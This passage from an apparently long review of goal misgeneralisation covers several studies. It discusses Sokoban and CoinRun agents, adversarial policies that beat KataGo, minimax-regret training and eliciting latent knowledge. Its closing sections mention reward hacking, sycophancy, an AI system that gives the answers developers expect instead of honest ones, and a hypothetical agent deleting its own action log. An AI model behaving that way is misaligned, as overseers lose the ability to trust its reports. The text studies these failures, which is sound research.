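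Such a habit could survive training because of how the agent is rewarded. It loses 0.1 per step, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, and gains a further 10 for finishing. If we ignore discounting, an agent that solves a four-box level in 30 steps gets 4 + 10 − 3, or 11. One that places three boxes, jams the fourth and reaches a limit of 120 steps gets 3 − 12, or −9. Six steps of pacing lose the agent 0.6, so they increase its expected total if they raise the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points.

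About three-quarters of the early loops disappeared when Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent six thinking steps at the start, though some loops could still have been mistakes. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller they made that penalty, the more often these agents stood still, while the total number of steps spent pacing or waiting stayed about the same.

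The two studies disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think the process closely resembles bidirectional search. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that the network compares the values of several plans before choosing one and found none, though they have low confidence in this result. The answer would determine whether the network is an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, but the finding that the plan improves with time holds either way.

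Extra thinking time also has limits. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the network's final layers with simple probes so that it could play on larger grids. It then solved long zig-zag levels of up to 15 by 15 squares, but failed at 16 by 16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had. These levels required a long plan but no clever choices. The network may have been unable to carry information that far, or the probes may have caused the failure.

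### Go programs that search and still lose

Search helped much less in Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position. Before each move, KataGo explores a tree of possible continuations, evaluates each new position with the network, and uses the results to update its estimates for the positions that led there. The amount of search is measured in visits, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

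The researchers trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary plays Go badly and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by reaching positions in which KataGo wrongly evaluates a large group of its own stones as safe.

The adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games at 4,096 visits against a version of KataGo with an added rule that stopped it from passing too early. Without that rule, the results were as follows:

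| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search clearly helps, since KataGo won 28% of games at ten million visits and under 3% at 4,096. But that is about 2,400 times as much search, and ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The difference between 82% and 72% could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only 50 games.

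The network's judgement helps explain why search is so inefficient here. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it lost the group. A search that relies on this estimate is unlikely to examine the danger, and it finds the mistake only if it follows the moves almost to the capture. As a simplified example, if a search considers four moves in every position, looking one move further ahead takes four times as many visits, so 2,400 times as many visits lets it look only five or six moves further. A network that judged the position correctly would not need this extra search.

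KataGo appears to have had the right goal, since nothing in these games suggests that it was aiming for anything but a win, but it evaluated the position incorrectly. This fits the explanation based on wrong models of the world better than the one based on wrong goals. KataGo's great strength in ordinary games did not prevent the error.

### Search after defensive retraining

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including positions of this kind in its training. The old adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a retrained version of KataGo. The adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games, but it suggests that search was more useful to KataGo after the retraining.

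Later results are less encouraging, and show that retraining and heavy search together still left KataGo with a serious weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a new adversary against the strongest KataGo network of May 2024, which had had more than twice as much of this defensive training. The adversary won 56% of games even though KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Both KataGo and the adversary had changed since the earlier tests, so we can't tell from these figures how much the retraining helped.

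The researchers also built their own defence by having a version of KataGo and an adversary take turns training against each other for nine rounds. The last adversary won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defence, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. More search therefore removed nearly all of one weakness but left much of another in the same program, although the two adversaries used variants of the same basic strategy.

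Changing the type of network didn't remove the problem either. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's convolutional network. The program still lost 78% of games to an adversary at 65,536 visits. They suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that plays only against itself may rarely explore the positions it misjudges. If so, making up for that missing experience with more search during a game would take a lot of computation.

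### When running out of resources ends the task

An agent with accurate beliefs can also take risks that its designers would reject. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse agents that must stop when they run out of a resource, such as money or a user's patience. The agent starts with a budget b, and each reward R is added to it or taken from it. The episode ends if the budget reaches zero. Since the agent can't lose more than it has, a reward of R counts for it as

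max(−b, R).

The value of a budget b at step t, for an agent that follows a policy π, is then

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ over b′ > 0 of P(b′ | b, π) v_{t+1}(b′),

where b′ is the budget after the next action. The first term leaves out any loss beyond the budget, which makes gambling more attractive. The second term contains future rewards, which the agent gets only if it survives, and this makes caution more attractive.

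In their main example, an assistant can ask a user for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The user's satisfaction is the budget, and the user leaves if it runs out. The table shows the average reward for one more reply, first in full and then as it counts for an agent with a budget of 10:

| Reply | Possible rewards | Full average | Average with a budget of 10 |
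|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With one reply left, the agent gives the extremely detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user on average. A larger penalty for the worst result wouldn't change this, because the agent counts both −100 and −1,000 as −10. The designers would have to make a safer reply more attractive, for example by raising the reward for asking for more detail above 9.

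Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these effects. With a large enough budget, the agent chooses the action with the highest average reward, and the budget it needs to do so shrinks as the end approaches. When the budget is small, the best choice can depend on how many steps are left. With many left, it can be optimal to choose the action most likely to keep the agent going, even if that action earns less. Near the end, it can be optimal to choose the action with the best possible gains and ignore its worst losses. Each theorem requires certain conditions on the rewards and survival probabilities, and assumes that the agent knows all the probabilities, has a single resource and finds the best policy.

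### Whether more reasoning brings out the gamble

The researchers suggest that such behaviour will appear in AI systems once they can reason well enough. The paper's theorems don't establish this, because they compare different budgets and numbers of remaining steps for an agent that always reasons perfectly.

The idea was tested informally with a game. The player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always adds $1. The gold coin adds or takes away $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the money runs out. Over three rounds, the best plan that starts with silver leaves the player with $6.50 on average, and the best plan that starts with gold leaves $6.88. Starting with gold is therefore slightly better for a player who never has to pay a debt.

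The result is very different for someone who has to cover the player's losses. Half the time, the player loses the first toss and is left with a debt of $9. Otherwise, the gold-first plan ends with an average of $11.50 after all debts. The overall average is $1.25, while choosing silver three times guarantees $4.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to three reasoning models of the time, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and to two models that don't. When the prompt told them to take as long as they needed, all three reasoning models chose gold in the three-round game, and the other two models chose silver. When the prompt told the reasoning models to answer quickly and intuitively, they also chose silver.

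This fits the suggestion, but the researchers say they didn't aim for statistically significant results. The instruction to answer intuitively may also have changed more than the amount of reasoning. A correct choice also didn't always come from correct reasoning. In a ten-round version, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose silver, but it counted the gold coin's full $10 loss even when the player had less than that. In the shorter game, it had correctly limited the loss to the money the player had.

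More computation can also make an agent more cautious. In the ten-round game, a player who always chooses silver ends with $11. Starting with gold gives a 50% chance of having $11 with nine rounds left, a position worth about $20, so the gamble is worth about $10. An agent that can plan all ten rounds therefore starts with silver, while one that can plan only three rounds ahead acts as if the game were about to end and starts with gold. Whether extra planning makes an agent take more or less risk depends on how much of the future it was leaving out.

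### An experiment to separate the causes

The early push in Sokoban and the short-sighted gamble in the ten-round game result from too little computation, because the agent achieves its own goal better when it thinks further ahead. The stopped car on the motorway and the gold coin in the three-round game are errors that more computation can make worse, because the unwanted behaviour earns reward and a more capable agent is more likely to find it. KataGo's losses are a third kind of failure. More search makes them less common, but it only compensates for a faulty judgement and doesn't correct it.

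Extra computation could remove goal misgeneralisation or leave it in place, depending on how the agent evaluates the results. Search helped the go-right agent in the corridor only because the search was for the coin. If it had been for the right-hand end, searching further would only have helped the agent get there.

The Sokoban network would be a good subject for an experiment on this. In training, every target would lie on a red square, and there would be no other red squares. The reward would be correct, since the network would receive it only for putting boxes on targets. In the test levels, four red squares would lie away from the four targets, and both sets would be equally easy to fill. Researchers would count the boxes on targets and on red squares, with and without thinking steps.

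With more thinking steps, the agent should put more boxes on targets if it failed because it had too little time to plan, and more boxes on red squares if it had learned to fill those. A control group would train on levels where the red squares had no relation to the targets. If these agents solved the test levels with the same amount of thinking, the levels would not be too hard, and the original agent's failures would have to come from what it had learned.

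The researchers would repeat this with networks of several sizes and save copies of each at several points in training. Larger networks usually learn faster, so comparing networks only after the same number of steps would confuse the effect of capacity with how much each network had learned. To separate the two, they could also compare networks that earned the same return on the training levels. If the larger ones put more boxes on targets and fewer on red squares, capacity would be reducing goal misgeneralisation. If they instead filled the red squares more reliably, capacity would be making the agents better at pursuing the wrong goal.

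## Does more varied training remove the failures?

The CoinRun agent trained on 100,000 levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them, so more such levels would not have taught it to turn back for a coin. More varied training can correct a proxy goal only if pursuing the proxy loses reward in some of the training situations. Researchers have therefore studied how many of these situations an agent needs and how to find them during training.

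### How much variety an agent needs

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, changing only how often the coin was placed randomly. Placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents far less likely to miss the coin in test levels, and higher percentages helped more.

The maze agents needed much more variety. During training, the researchers moved the cheese around only within a top-right region whose size they set between 1 and 16. Agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But the researchers were surprised that agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

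When the cheese is placed in a region several cells wide, an agent could learn to go to the top right and then head for the cheese once it is close. That rule works in every training maze and fails only when the cheese is far from that corner. Simply going to the corner would fail in most training mazes, because the cheese is usually elsewhere in the region. In CoinRun, the random coins could be anywhere the agent could reach. This may be why a few levels that covered the whole range of positions helped more than many mazes that covered one corner of it.

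### When a proxy is good enough for training

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically when ordinary training can leave a proxy goal in place. They classify levels by comparing the intended goal with a particular proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, so training there can't discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy optimally. In a distinguishing level, at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return on the intended goal by more than some amount C.

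Suppose an agent always starts in cell 5 of the ten-cell corridor. The coin is in cell 10 in 999 of 1,000 training levels, and in cell 1 in the remaining level. Without discounting, "go to the coin" has an average return of 1 and "go right" has an average return of 0.999.

Real training rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore assume that training may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance, ε, of the best. If ε is 0.01, "go right" is one such policy. If the coin is in cell 1 in nine out of ten levels after training, the average return of "go right" falls to 0.1.

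Their theorem generalises this example. Let returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β the share afterwards. If α is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best return in training, but after training it pursues the proxy optimally and falls short of the best return by more than βC. They prove this with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α.

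The theorem shows only that ordinary training can produce such a policy. Several policies may be acceptable, and the one training finds still depends on inductive bias. In the corridor, designers could rule out "go right" by putting the coin in cell 1 in 2% of training levels, which would lower that policy's average return to 0.98. They could also train until the tolerance fell below 0.001.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

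Designers could instead have an adversary choose the training levels. For any policy, the adversary picks the mixture of levels Λ on which that policy's expected regret, G, is greatest. Training then looks for the policy whose greatest regret is smallest:

π\* = arg min over π of [max over Λ of G(π, Λ)].

This objective is called minimax expected regret. In the corridor, the adversary puts the coin in cell 1 every time against a "go right" policy, which gives a regret of 1, even though only one ordinary training level in 1,000 looks like this. "Go to the coin" has no regret in any level, so a tolerance of 0.01 rules out "go right". It also rules out a policy that turns left for the coin only 90% of the time, because its regret in the worst level is 0.1. Under ordinary training, the same policy would lose only 0.0001 on average.

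Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return on every mixture of the available levels. Their proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy could then act optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore on every mixture of levels. They also prove the converse.

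The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose some levels have two identical doors, only one of which hides a coin, and the agent may open just one. No policy can keep its worst-case regret below 0.5 in these levels. Reducing regret below 0.5 in other levels doesn't improve the worst case, so minimax training could produce a policy that misses a visible coin half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that Beukman and colleagues' refinement of the objective could fix this.

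An adversary that looks for levels where the agent earns little reward can choose unsolvable ones, such as mazes where walls surround the cheese, and the agent can't learn anything from these. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this kind of adversary, about 80% of the mazes it kept in most tests were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. An adversary that looks for high regret avoids unsolvable mazes because no policy could have done better in them.

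### What happened in three grid worlds

To test the theory, the researchers built three environments on 13-by-13 grids. In the first, the cheese was in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and anywhere in distinguishing ones. In the second, the cheese was on a dish or apart from it, and reaching either ended the episode. The agent's observations marked the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn about. The third was a version of keys and chests in which most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests.

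They varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried none and all. All the agents learned with PPO, but the researchers compared three ways of choosing levels:

- Domain randomisation, the ordinary method, draws new levels at random from the training mixture.
- Robust prioritised level replay also draws levels at random, but stores up to 4,096 of those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them.
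- ACCEL does the same and also makes altered copies of the stored levels, for example by moving a wall. In the main tests, these edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

If one level in 1,000 were distinguishing, a random sample of 4,096 levels would contain only about four. As the agent masters the ordinary levels, its regret falls on those levels but stays high on the four distinguishing ones. The adversary therefore keeps those four and trains the agent on them repeatedly, while ACCEL also fills its store with similar levels.

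The adversary needs the best possible return in a level to calculate regret. The researchers tried computing it exactly with a path-finding program written for each environment. They also tried substituting the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, which works even where no such program exists.

The results depended on the environment:

| Environment | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed | Results of regret-based training |
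|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Most versions did better than ordinary training at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with estimated regret |

Below these shares, the agents trained with domain randomisation still performed well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went skilfully to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they needed. They had therefore learned to play the game, but they pursued the proxy goal.

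ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. At that rate, a run of 200 million steps draws about 16 distinguishing levels, assuming each batch of 32,768 steps draws 256 new levels. The adversary has to identify the distinguishing levels when they appear and then get as much training from them as it can.

Regret-based training took about twice as long because the adversary had to try out extra levels, but the extra time doesn't seem to explain its advantage. In the dish environment, the researchers ran domain randomisation for up to 1.5 billion steps, more than seven times the usual length. With one distinguishing level in 1,000, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish, as we would expect if longer training lowers the tolerance. At smaller shares, it still did worse than most regret-based methods did after 200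 million steps.

The amount of variety an agent needs also depends on how its observations represent the environment. When the observations marked the dish only once, as they did the cheese, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Marking the dish more times made domain randomisation much more likely to fail, but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The 2% figure from CoinRun is therefore no guide to how much variety another agent would need.

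### Where regret-based training still failed

The theorem guarantees success for any training mixture, but in practice the methods did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. An adversary can't choose a level it has never encountered. If the training mixture has no distinguishing levels, level replay has none to store, and ACCEL has none either unless its edits can create them. When the researchers let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented goal misgeneralisation even without distinguishing levels in the original mixture.

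That success depended on which edits the researchers allowed. They knew that the position of the cheese mattered, so they let ACCEL change it. Designers who didn't suspect that their agent was using location as a proxy might have let ACCEL change only the walls.

Estimated regret caused the failure in keys and chests. Suppose a level has three chests that an ideal policy would open, but the agent spends so long collecting keys that it has always opened just one. If we ignore discounting, its true regret is 2. But its best and average returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0. An ordinary level in which it usually opens two chests and once opened three has a higher estimated regret, so the adversary chooses that level instead. ACCEL then fills its store with altered copies of the wrong levels. The researchers suggest that this is why ACCEL did even worse than level replay, which makes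 no copies.

Averages also hid some failures. The researchers took policies trained on the cheese-in-the-corner mazes and tested each in 122 versions of one maze, moving only the cheese. Policies trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some still reliably missed it in certain positions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect their approach to improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare situations with high regret. The adversary would still need a way to tell what the best policy could have achieved in those situations.

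### Generating several possible goals

Another approach is to have the agent identify the ambiguity itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested an algorithm called ACE on *CoinRun* levels with randomly placed coins. The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it saw which situations earned reward. It then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, saving images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the earlier ones and produced two hypotheses about what earned reward, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

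The researchers used the hypotheses in two ways. A "prudent" agent tried to maximise the average of the two possible rewards. For another agent, a person looked at an image typical of each hypothesis and picked the right one, which required a single bit of human feedback. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the chosen hypothesis to calculate its own reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

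| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random, sometimes jumping | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The paper's full title claims to have solved goal misgeneralisation, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The results don't show how many of these misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from accidents or getting stuck. There is some evidence that the agent's goal had changed, since in one level it went back for a coin while the ordinary agent stayed at the wall. ACE is a proprietary algorithm, and the company that owns it took part in the study.

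The method needs images from the new environment, though not rewards, so it can't help an agent the first time it meets an unexpected situation. It also works only if one of the hypotheses is correct. Prudence requires an agent that can satisfy both hypotheses. In the dish environment, reaching either object ends the episode, so a prudent agent would still have to choose between them.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) later gave the human's role to a language model in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They paused an agent's training on mazes with cheese near the top right corner and showed 300 of its runs to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of their queries, the model pointed out that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. It suggested putting the cheese elsewhere.

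The researchers ran the agent in such mazes without training it there. They asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two runs was better, and used 1,800 such comparisons to train a model of the reward. The agent then finished its training in the original mazes with this new reward. In the test mazes, it did better than an ordinary agent for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region and about as well for the other three.

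The new reward didn't help when the cheese was in the same corner of every training maze. According to Nait El Barj and Sautory, the reward model had learned to penalise going to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else, but the agent never received this penalty because that never happened in those mazes.

### Asking an expert

If designers can't create distinguishing situations in advance, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Danesh and colleagues, 2024) studied agents that try to detect unfamiliar situations and can then ask an expert what to do, at a penalty. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention this as an alternative when every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing.

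Asking is worthwhile if the expected loss from a mistake is greater than the penalty for asking. Suppose asking a question reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 and pursuing the wrong goal reduces it by 1. The agent should then ask whenever the chance that its learned goal is wrong is above 5%. But it may have no good way to estimate that chance. A detector that looks for strange images might miss a moved coin, and one sensitive enough to detect it might also flag thousands of harmless differences, so the penalties for asking would add up.

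The expert must also be available in time and know the right answer. This is reasonable to assume for a mouse in a maze, where a person can see the cheese, but less so if the agent knows more about the situation than the expert does.

### What broad competence implies about a world model

If varied training does produce an agent that performs well almost everywhere, the agent must have learned something about how its world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) and Richens and colleagues (2025) made this claim precise. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises their results as showing that an agent that is close to optimal across a large enough range of tasks must have an internal model of the world, and that researchers can recover this model from the agent's behaviour.

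Researchers can recover a model from an optimal agent's choices because the point at which it switches between options depends on the facts about its environment. Suppose an agent chooses between two doors, and researchers want to infer its estimate of how often the left door gives a reward. They set the right door to give a reward 10% of the time, then 20%, and so on, telling the agent the rate each time. If the agent switches to the right door between 70% and 80%, it must be treating the left door's rate as somewhere in that range. An agent that always switches at the correct point has, in effect, learned the true rate.

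Lu and colleagues describe a version that changes the agent's goals but keeps the environment fixed. For example, a step on a slippery floor might succeed 72.5% of the time. The researchers offer the agent a choice between two goals, such as making exactly six successful steps in nine attempts or exactly seven, and repeat this for every pair of neighbouring numbers. An optimal agent prefers r successes to r + 1 exactly when the chance of success is below (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of attempts. With nine attempts, it will prefer seven to six and seven to eight, so its estimate must be between 70% and 80%. With 99 attempts, the same method narrows this to between 72% and 73%.

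For an agent that isn't optimal, the estimate is less precise. Let δ be the largest fraction by which its chance of reaching any of these goals falls short of the best possible chance. Lu and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability P is at most

[1/(2(n + 1)) + δP(1 − P)] / (1 − 2δ),

provided δ is below 0.5. With 99 attempts and a δ of 0.1, the recovered figure for the slippery floor would be within about 0.03 of the truth.

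Lu and colleagues also show that broad guarantees are unrealistic for imperfect agents. If an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions from its current state and goal alone, then for any allowed shortfall below 100%, there is some sufficiently long goal on which it will fall short by more. Small weaknesses can add up over a long task. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as an optimal one to complete each of 100 independent stages is only 37% as likely to complete them all. Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition (the step from one state to another after a particular action) at a time. An agent may have an accurate model of the floor it often crosses and a poor one of a door it rarely uses.

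These theorems are more relevant to the wrong-model explanation than to the question of goals. They imply that an agent can't be nearly optimal everywhere while its model is badly wrong about something that affects success. But they assume an agent that already performs well on the goals researchers specify. They don't show that varied training will produce such an agent, or that an agent with a good model will have the goal its designers intended.

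### Situations that nobody can score correctly

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels is right. The other methods also need a person choosing between two images, a language model comparing runs, or an expert to supply the right answer. This is easy in a grid world, because a program can read the cheese's position.

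*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that developers train to answer questions about the weather from a weather station's reports. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed, which the station measures, but they can't directly check its answers about sunshine, which the station doesn't measure. The system may still be able to infer sunshine from the other measurements.

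Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain of producing an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. An honest system would report what it believes, but another system could predict which answer the developers would judge to be true and give that one. As long as the developers' judgements are correct, the two systems give the same answers and earn the same reward. The result holds even if training accepts only agents that perform optimally after every possible distribution shift, because the system that predicts the developers' judgements can meet that standard too.

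The minimax theorem doesn't contradict this, because it guarantees success only as measured by the reward that designers actually use. If that reward is wrong in the distinguishing situations, searching for those situations can make the outcome worse. Suppose the station's wind gauge, which the developers also use to mark answers, jams on one day in 1,000 and shows no wind. On those days, the honest system correctly concludes from other evidence that it is windy, and the developers mark it wrong. Its average score is 0.999, while the system that predicts the developers' marks scores 1.

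With a tolerance of 0.01, ordinary training could produce either system. An adversary that maximizes regret would choose only the days when the gauge was jammed, because on those days the honest system has a regret of 1 and the other has none. Minimax training would therefore rule out the honest system. If the developers noticed the jams and removed those days from training, training could again produce either system.

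A second, working gauge would solve this problem, because developers could then reward the right answer on the days that matter. But there may be no such check for a question that only the system can work out. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare situations and encourage safe behaviour there, instead of trusting the reward function.

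The impossibility result also leaves two ways for training to succeed. Inductive bias might favour the honest system, since the theorem rules out only certainty. Developers could also use evidence from inside the system, because the theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour. They would then have to distinguish what the system believes from what it expects them to believe. Mini and colleagues' work on the maze network shows how hard it can be to isolate even the network's representation of cheese.

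## Do language-model agents fail systematically or at random?

An agent can also use a pretrained language model as its policy. The model receives a description of the agent's situation, often writes out its reasoning, and then writes the next action. Such an agent differs from the CoinRun and maze agents in several ways that affect how it fails.

A language-model agent can already read a map and head for a likely goal before it earns any reward, whereas a CoinRun agent begins by pressing buttons at random. The language model also goes through several kinds of training. Brown and Young list the usual ones as learning from large amounts of text, further training on examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each stage could leave preferences behind, as earlier targets did in their maze agents.

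A language model's training distribution is hard to describe. The CoinRun researchers knew that the coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level during training, but nobody can list everything in a language model's training data. When Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested models in some well-known environments, they left all explanation out of the prompts in case the training data already included descriptions of those environments. So we often can't tell whether a language model has failed because of distribution shift. It is easier to find out whether it makes the same error every time, as we would expect if it had a wrong goal, or a different error each time.

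### Splitting errors into bias and variance

The strongest case for inconsistent failure comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave a model the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its average error into two parts. Bias² is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how far its individual answers spread around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions:

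error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance).

It is 0 if the model answers each question the same way every time, and 1 if all its error comes from inconsistency.

In the multiple-choice tests, each answer assigns a probability to every option, and the error is −ln of the probability assigned to the right one. The researchers compute the average answer by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Bias² and variance are then KL divergences, the measure Esponda and Pouzo used for wrong beliefs.

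Suppose a question has two options. One model gives the right option a probability of 90% on half its attempts and 10% on the other half. Its error averages 1.20. Its average answer gives each option 50%, so bias² is 0.69 and variance is 0.51. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is therefore 42%. A second model gives the right option a probability of 30% on every attempt. Its error is also 1.20, but all of it is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.

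In the coding tests, each attempt scores 1 for every unit test it passes and 0 for every one it fails, and the error is the average squared distance from a perfect score. If a model passes a particular test with probability p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, and variance makes up a fraction p of that total, so the error-incoherence for that test equals its pass rate.

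### Longer reasoning, larger models and repeated attempts

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about a model's attitudes to AI risks. These models all came out in 2025, so the results need repeating on newer ones.

In all these tests, error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer on average or took more actions. On the software repairs, o3-mini was the most consistent model on short tasks, but its error-incoherence rose fastest as tasks got longer. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

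Longer reasoning could be a sign of a harder question, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts had higher error-incoherence, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models had lower error on every group of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, and the researchers call that rise noisy. A rise doesn't mean that a model has become less reliable, because bias can fall faster than variance. For example, if a tenfold increase in size cuts bias² from 0.8 to 0.16 and variance from 0.2 to 0.10, total error falls from 1 to 0.26 while error-incoherence rises from 20% to 38%.

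The effect of size was clearer in an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective before they could pursue it reliably. But every training example demonstrated the same objective, and the data contained no proxy like the end of a CoinRun level, which predicted reward as well as the coin did. This result therefore can't show that networks usually learn the intended goal when a proxy is available.

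A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This is a reason to doubt that long reasoning itself makes models inconsistent. An attempt may instead run long because the model's reasoning has become confused.

Averaging several answers helped more. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. If a single answer has a bias² of 0.4 and a variance of 0.6, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.02 and error-incoherence from 60% to under 5%. Averaging is impractical for an agent whose actions have lasting effects, because it can't restore a deleted file and try again.

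Training a model to be more consistent doesn't always make it better behaved. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven such methods to 108 models that already misbehaved in some way. The methods generally reduced the exploitation of faulty rewards but increased sycophancy.

### Whether inconsistent errors mean there is no goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM objects in a forum post, *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, that error-incoherence does not measure how harmful the remaining errors are. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but could still pursue a goal that people oppose.

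RobertM also disputes the claim about size. In the Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters), error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. One of the researchers replied in the comments that greater intelligence at least didn't consistently make errors more coherent, and that the effect of task length was much more robust. In another reply, the team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

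The replies also claim that a model that deceived its designers in pursuit of a hidden goal would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. This is true only if it does so on most attempts. Suppose two agents each do a task properly 90% of the time. The first fails only by deleting the log of its own actions, while the second makes one of ten unrelated mistakes, all equally likely. If we treat each outcome as a category and measure squared error, error-incoherence is 90% for the first agent and 94.5% for the second. The measure barely distinguishes them, even though two failures picked at random always match for the first agent and match only 10% of the time for the second.

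A predictable model can also seem inconsistent. For the GPQA and MMLU questions, the researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt as well as the random seed. If a model always gave one wrong answer after some examples and a different one after others, its errors would count as variance even though the prompt determined them. Mini and colleagues' maze network, which went to the cheese or the corner depending on the layout, would also look inconsistent to an observer who averaged over layouts. One commenter adds that the best strategy in some games is to choose at random.

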